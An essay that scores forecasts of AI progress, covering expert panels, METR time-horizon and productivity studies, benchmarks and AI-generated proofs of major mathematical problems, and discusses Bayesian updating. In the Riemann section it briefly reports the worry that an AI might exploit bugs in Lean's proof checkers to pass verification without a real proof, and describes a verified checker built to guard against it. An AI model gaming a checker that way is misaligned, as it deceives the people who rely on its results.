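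Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for computer security, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the results are some evidence that these respondents predicted AI's effects less well than its benchmark scores.

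### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel survey should eventually provide a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes its first 339 experts as a mixture of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, respondents give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

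About half of the variation in these forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. So even when a result is far above the median forecast, some of the panel may have expected it.

So far, the panel's short-term forecasts have mostly been too low. GPT-5.2 has already scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, far above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says the final result can't be lower than 33%, even if later sets of problems prove harder. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher that at least one of several such systems would. The forecast was too low, but the result is weaker evidence about AI's ability than the two percentages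 suggest.

In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time instead of half, for the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, which is METR's long-run estimate for its 50% horizon, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

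Superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress. Their median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The measurement is uncertain. METR treats the time that people need for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026, on LessWrong) estimates that a systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published figure of 3.1 hours could mean anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The panel can still score a forecast of METR's published figure, but someone who wants to know how long a task AI can really handle should update less on that figure than on the trend.

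*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026, including forecasts by Todd himself, who had joined the panel in August 2025. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was higher than most but still too low. He thought his forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon was on track.

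He also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel's organisers had shown respondents a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study, but a later version implied about 4.1%. A respondent who predicted 4% therefore expected the share to double, whereas the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% was only about 40%. If those last two figures measure the same thing, these forecasters underestimated how much people were using AI but overestimated how fast its use was growing.

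Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies came closest overall but were slightly too optimistic. By his reckoning, what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. He makes a similar judgement about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project. Overall, events moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, but in September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave for the largest AI company. *AI 2027* described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast, so the somewhat slower pace of events isn't a clear miss.

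Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much. His own forecast of $225 billion in year-end revenue for the AI companies may be too high, though the result could still fall within his range.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misinterpreted one of the panel's forecasts. Members predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported their answers as the probabilities of those three outcomes. But a member who is 60% sure that progress will be slow, and who expects the whole panel to agree in 2030 on how fast it was, may give close to 100% as her best single guess for the share choosing "slow". The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem.

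### METR's trial with programmers

Experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help programmers in a study by METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

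The researchers also described the trial in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered each up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The economists expected AI to shorten the work by 39%, the machine-learning experts by 38% and the programmers by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. Even after the trial, the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

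The programmers' estimates of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They could tell fairly well which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

The experts had some basis for their optimism, since two earlier studies with artificial programming tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%. But Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less in their trial because the projects were large and complicated and the programmers already knew them very well. Although the experts had received information about both factors, they apparently relied too much on the earlier studies and too little on these differences.

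The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which excludes anything like the 38% time saving that the experts expected. But the true slowdown could have been small, and the trial covered only one kind of work with tools from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the time those ten took to do tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and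 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing programmers and tasks. It estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. The experts may therefore have been right that AI would save programmers time but wrong about the year, though neither trial confirms a saving as large as they predicted.

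### Benchmarks and other measures

Other forecasts also suggest that the direction of the error depends on what people are predicting. In 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI on Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. The pooled forecasts were too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Across all 69 questions, they showed no bias in either direction. But some of the questions had little to do with AI's abilities, such as those about computing power, which mostly concerned supercomputers that researchers use for scientific simulations.

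Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are the easiest tasks for AI companies to train their models on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new tests included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

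None of the scored exercises asked forecasters about tasks like these. The underestimates on MATH and Cybench are therefore good evidence that people should raise their forecasts for similar tests, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate AI's judgement. Similarly, a forecaster who overestimated how much time AI would save programmers in the METR trial may still underestimate how well it will do on programming benchmarks.

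### How many separate mistakes there were

If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But one general improvement in language models could raise all four scores at once. The chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the figure for the olympiad alone, if the olympiad result always came with the other three. An observer who treated the results as four separate failures would therefore lose far too much trust in the superforecasters.

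The exercises also overlap. MATH and MMLU were in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, so some of the same advances count against forecasters twice. Many of the panel's questions depend on how fast the leading companies improve their models, so underestimating that pace could make the forecasts of programming scores, time horizons and revenue all come out too low. The two climate forecasts may have been too optimistic for the same reason, such as slow investment in clean technology, so they aren't necessarily independent errors.

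People can partly allow for this by asking what a forecaster would have needed to know to avoid each miss. For most of the benchmarks, forecasters needed to know that language models would improve faster than before. The Cybench forecasters also needed to know that companies would publish their scores. The revenue forecasters needed to know how quickly customers would start paying.

### Which surprises people report

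Suppose forecasters answer 100 unrelated questions about AI progress and are perfectly calibrated. About ten results will be above their 90th percentile and about ten below their 10th. If writers report all ten of the high results but only two of the low ones, readers will hear of twelve surprises, and in ten of them AI will have done better than forecast. They will conclude that forecasters expect too little of AI, although these forecasters had no such bias.

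Organisers can avoid this problem by fixing a list of questions in advance and scoring every one. The AI Digest survey did this, except where OpenAI had dropped a category of risk. But the organisers still chose the questions. Steinhardt's contest used a benchmark his own group had made, and a different selection might have included more benchmarks like the robustness test, where progress was slower than forecast.

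Scoring forecasts before their deadline creates another bias. If someone predicts that a time horizon will reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a result above 3.4 hours in June is enough to show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. A reviewer in October will find some of the underestimates and almost none of the overestimates, even if the two are equally common. Todd's review has this problem for every forecast about the end of 2026, but not for those about 2025.

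The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament probably has this bias too. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win a gold medal, so the question had an answer by 2025 only because AI had won one by then. Otherwise, the question would presumably have stayed open and been left out of the average. Without this question, the average probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30.0% for domain experts. Both averages still look much too low, so this bias explains only a small part of the forecasters' error.

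In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. She may well be right, since one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. But METR's 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests included few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The estimate was a good reason to raise the forecast, but it did not yet show that the forecast had missed.

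### Whether simple rules did better

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

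The Forecasting Research Institute partly explains the result by pointing out that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions but would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The result gives forecasters good reason to start from a trend, but a rule that did best across all 38 questions may not be best for AI.

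A forecaster who follows a trend also has to choose which one. A time horizon of five hours in mid-January would grow to about 16 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and to about 37 if it doubled every four. METR's data gave some support for both rates. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles are close to these two results, and she set her median between them. Todd explains his early errors in a similar way. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

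Forecasters erred in both directions because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped path. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents' forecasts were too high because they expected the rapid gains to continue to around 90%.

A single surprising score can also distort forecasters' choice of which trend to extrapolate. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI's o3 model and about 10% too high after it. Respondents were right to raise their forecasts after o3, but as a group they raised them slightly too far.

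### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions did not show whose views about AI's long-term dangers to trust. The correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. AI was only one of several subjects among the 38 scored questions, so the measure is weak evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting AI in particular.

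The AI Digest survey allows a closer comparison, because the accuracy scores used for it covered only AI benchmarks. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). If both groups predicted the year's benchmark scores about equally well, the likelihood ratio between their views was near 1, and the scores gave an observer little reason to favour either. Epoch AI points out that some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure progress towards human-level AI well.

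A more direct test will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

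## Mathematics: from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The tournament's remaining questions stay open until 2030, but in mathematics, forecasters have already seen several results that they had given low probabilities. In sixteen months, AI went from winning a gold medal in a contest for school pupils to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, is about 2% |
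| July 2025 | AI systems reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| End of 2025 | The best FrontierMath score is about 40% |
| July 2026 | Several AI systems get full marks at the olympiad |
| September 2026 | The best FrontierMath score is 94%, and OpenAI announces a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 377 more mathematical results |
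| November 2026 | A mathematician at Anthropic releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certifies it |

### A bet on the olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI system would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano set out their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

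A gold medal was therefore twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so an observer who saw one should double the odds on Yudkowsky's view. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.84/0.92, or 0.91, and those odds should fall by about 9%. Someone who began by giving the two views equal probability would end with 67% on Yudkowsky's after a gold medal and 48% without one. Christiano measured these updates in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

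A reader objected that doubling was far too much, because neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved his advice about doubling to a footnote. The factor of 2 is correct for the two olympiad forecasts, but observers mostly wanted to know whose general view of AI to trust. Either man could have held the same view and given a different forecast after a few more hours of thought.

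Christiano also wrote that gold might raise his credence in transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his credence in a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, conservation of expected evidence implies that four years without it should have lowered these figures to 23.7% and 28.3%. He expected to learn little about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

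AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that the prediction market on the question had correctly resolved to "yes". But Cotra notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that all of them failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and had said he would update somewhat less on a gold without it. By his own rule, his credence in transformative AI by 2040 should have risen, but to less than 40%.

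A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest had warned Christiano that winning a gold medal might be much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. In 2015, for instance, five of the six problems were types a specialised program might solve, so it could have scored 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the sixth. A medal won that way would have been weak evidence about AI in general.

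Several systems removed this doubt by scoring 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 olympiad. In January, Cotra had put the chance of an AI solving that year's hardest problem at about 80%, so the result gave her little reason to change her mind. Christiano, by contrast, had thought such a result nearly impossible before 2026.

Other forecasts in 2022 differed much more than the two bettors' did. One trader bet the Manifold market down from 58% to 40%, while the superforecasters in that year's tournament gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance. Yudkowsky won the bet, though he too had thought the result improbable. An observer choosing between Christiano's 8% and the market's 40% should then have multiplied the odds in favor of the market's forecast by five.

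### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems are hard, but school pupils can solve them in a few hours. FrontierMath contains problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. The best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

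The rise from 40% to 94% in nine months was close to the earlier trend when measured in odds, which are a better guide to acceleration than percentages because benchmark scores follow an S-curve. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the odds of a correct answer rose about 33-fold, from about 1:49 to 2:3. At that rate of growth, the score in September 2026 would have been 90%. The starting figure of 2% is imprecise, but a true figure of 1% or 3% would change the extrapolated score only to 94% or 87%.

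Most of the panel's error therefore came from underestimating how fast AI was already improving in 2025. Someone who saw the 40% score that December could have predicted what followed by extrapolating the odds, without assuming a breakthrough.

The extrapolation couldn't show whether AI would also solve unsolved problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem by December 2027. He explains that he hadn't expected FrontierMath to saturate so soon and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

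### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, states this one in four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

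On 3 September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that a solution generated mainly by AI was becoming increasingly realistic. Five days later, OpenAI announced one to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) begins with a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The company then set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, using a new internal model. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

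Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and proved that they can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of some 10,000 had proved version C, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as well as version D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

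OpenAI solved one of the six problems it tried, but its failure to solve the other five is weak evidence of what the system can't do, because the company took agents off them early.

The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of AI, including OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says nobody looked at the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models. Any such data could have supplied useful methods but probably not the solution, because the pair had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes at the time.

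The proof has since met other objections. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Readers therefore can't rely on the Lean check to confirm the written argument, but the mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof invalid.

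In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove that the equations can break down without any outside force, again with a version in Lean. This is the stronger result, because a force of zero is still a smooth force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described the proof's general strategy as broadly clear, though the paper needed more work.

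The Clay Institute won't give an official verdict until the proof has been published in an approved outlet, scrutinized for at least two years and broadly accepted by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. A forecasting question that depends on the institute's decision can't resolve positively before the end of 2028, even though AI proved version C in September 2026.

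### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of it and of a more general version in about 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

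Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI: does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? People could therefore judge this proof by a standard that nobody had designed for it.

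In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two groups explained how the proof passed all four tests:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in Mathlib.
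- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last test had become more important during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an AI try this unless asked, but he had built a checker that was formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code. Checks like these make a false report unlikely enough to convince even an observer who had thought the result nearly impossible.

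In separate checks published in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version released on 25 November.

A human proof released on the same day did much worse. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. An observer relying only on human readers would have had good reason to doubt either proof for years.

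### The forecasts beside the results

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize-type problem was about 2054. The median in the previous year's survey was about 2050, so the date moved later despite a year of progress, though each survey had a new set of respondents.

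The expert panel's 2025 question was easier to satisfy because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. In late 2024, 73 Metaculus forecasters had considered a much shorter period in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa that ended in July 2025. Their median forecast was 1%.

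| Forecast | What AI had to do | Probability or median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Solve a problem of Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 | Met, unless the judge allows no human guidance |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist, by 2040 | 60% | Met |
| Metaculus, late 2024 | Solve a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
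| Metaculus, late 2024 | Solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | October 2039 | Still open |
| Todd | Solve a problem of Millennium Prize kind by December 2027 | 7% | Met early, with the same reservation about human guidance |

The 1% forecast was reasonable, since no such proof appeared before July 2025. Forecasters could still think AI would eventually be capable of one. On related questions, Metaculus gave a median date of October 2031 for the next solution of a Millennium problem and a 40% chance that AI would be the solver. If AI's chance of being the solver doesn't depend on the date, these figures imply a 20% chance that AI would solve one by then.

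The other forecasts were also less extreme than their dates suggest. If the AI Impacts respondents thought a solution had the same chance of arriving each year until it happened, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% by the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year, or 8% by the end of 2026. Most forecasters probably expected AI to improve, which would shift probability to later years and make these figures too high. Even so, typical experts had thought the proofs improbable rather than impossible.

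They also favour the panel's optimists over its doubters. Assuming the same chance of a solution each year, the panel's upper-quartile forecast (81% by 2040) implies a little over four times the probability of a solution by the end of 2026 that the lower-quartile forecast (30%) does. A few people had made much bolder forecasts than the panel. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the progress in July 2025, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

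How much human help the systems had matters for these questions and for what the proofs show. Alpöge guided Claude for months, while OpenAI got most of its 377 October results from a single prompt each. The Navier–Stokes agents had an intermediate amount of help, since OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the groups, but the agents did the mathematics. People who doubt that AI can work without an expert should therefore update more on the Navier–Stokes proof than on the Riemann proof, although the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

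### What the proofs should change about mathematics

Anyone who expected AI to take decades to settle a famous open problem should now expect more such proofs soon. Mathematicians' reasons for caution mostly concern what a proof normally provides besides showing that a result is true. Tao ranked the November results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof was readable, the Navier–Stokes proof was readable but unpolished, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Rubinstein and three AI systems have since written a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

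Tao had explained the concern before OpenAI's announcement. Whether fluids can break down has little practical importance, since engineers already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians wanted the problem solved because the attempt might produce ideas for later work, and he feared that an AI solution could spoil that opportunity. AI's poor writing supports his concern. Buckmaster called the first AI proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". Cotra had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top journal from scratch during 2026. By August she thought it had, in spirit, done more than that, but others doubted that it could explain its results well enough.

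The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can settle questions people have already stated. They are weaker evidence that it can develop theories people will use, but they don't show that it can't develop them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and a third mathematician had a readable Euler proof within three months of Buckmaster's complaint, though they may have done much of the rewriting themselves.

Some problems may also have been easier than they looked. Quanta Magazine traces both the Euler and Navier–Stokes results to a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. By 2023, they had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under an irregular outside force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. Anyone who knew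 about their work should have thought an AI solution more likely beforehand, and so should update less on seeing one.

This explanation fits the Riemann proof less well. Torres cites a number theorist's judgement that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, it also depends on human work, but every expert in the field had access to that work and none had found the proof.

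### From mathematics to other research

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to check. Software can accept or reject a Lean proof without an expert's opinion, so a company can let thousands of agents try ideas and keep only the proofs that pass. On this view, people should raise their forecasts for other research in which a computer can check the answer, such as designing algorithms or proving that software is free of certain bugs. They should raise their forecasts less for medicine or history, where checking an answer may take years or depend on judgement.

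The timing of OpenAI's work complicates this argument. The agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, so they apparently had to judge most of their reasoning without a complete formal check. If they could do that in mathematics, they might also do it in a field with no such check. But the model may have learned this judgement by training on many checkable problems, in which case it might not carry over to such a field.

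Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess match in which a computer beat the world champion. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory revealed almost nothing about whether computers would soon be able to do other jobs, and the comparison can therefore support a narrow update. But GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, also writes software and plays video games, so improvements in such models are more likely to show up in several fields at once.

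Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses: AI is improving slowly at everything, fast only where computers can check the answers, or fast at everything. The table uses invented probabilities to show how she should update, first on the proofs and then on disappointing results in other work, such as Epoch's finding in November that none of six models met its standard for employees.

| Hypothesis | Credence at first | Chance of the proofs | Credence after the proofs | Chance of the disappointing results | Credence after both |
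|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at everything | 50% | 2% | 9% | 90% | 11% |
| Fast only where computers can check | 30% | 20% | 55% | 90% | 65% |
| Fast at everything | 20% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 24% |

The proofs are equally probable under both "fast" hypotheses, so they can't help her choose between the two. They still raise "fast at everything" from 20% to 36%, because they make "slow at everything" much less likely. The disappointing results then lower "fast at everything" to 24%, while her belief in rapid progress on checkable work stays high.

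People who favour a broad update would dispute the equal chances. They could argue that organising thousands of agents for days, or combining ideas from many branches of number theory, requires abilities that most intellectual work also needs. If the observer agreed and gave the proofs a 40% chance under "fast at everything", her credence in that hypothesis after the proofs would be 53% instead of 36%. People who favour a narrow update could reply that human experts chose the problems and guided the work, so the AI needed less general ability than it seems.

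Cotra's forecasts for 2026 provide some evidence on this because they covered several kinds of task. In August, she judged that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, video games and game design were a bit ahead, and video and organising events were roughly on track. She had given about a 20% chance that an AI would plan a wedding for 100 guests by itself, and she knew of none that had. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

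She didn't think she should automatically raise her probability of much larger changes, such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Her results are evidence of faster progress in general, but the large differences between subjects are a reason not to apply the pace in mathematics to everything else.

The results in mathematics also overlap as evidence. Someone who followed Christiano's plan and raised their forecast of transformative AI after the olympiad gold should not raise it by the same amount again for each later proof. The gold medal should already have led them to expect more from AI in mathematics, so only later progress that still surprised them is new evidence.

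## How forecasts have been revised over time

Forecasters have repeatedly revised their views of AI as results like these arrived. A forecast stream is the series of credences that one person or group publishes on the same question. Many of the questions concern 2040 or later, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but the pattern of revisions gives some clue about whether a forecaster is responding sensibly to news.

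### Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction

Two economists, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed how to test a forecast stream without knowing what news the forecaster received. They compare two quantities:

belief movement = the sum of the squared changes in credence

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

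The product p(1 − p), where p is the credence, measures how unsure a forecaster is. It is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and falls to zero at 0 or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the sum of the squared changes in credence equals, on average, the total drop in this uncertainty. People who change their minds a lot should therefore usually end up more certain.

The proof needs only one step of the stream. Let p be the present credence and q the next one. The movement in this step minus the uncertainty reduction is

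(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and therefore for the whole stream.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a woman who watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives her credence that both will be heads. She starts at 1/4.

| Tosses | Her credences | Movement |
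|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty falls from 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 to zero, so the expected movement equals the reduction in uncertainty, although the two differ in every row.

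Movement is too high when a person's credences tend to drift back towards 50%. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier information produces this pattern. People who underreact or cling to a first impression tend to show too little movement for the certainty they reach.

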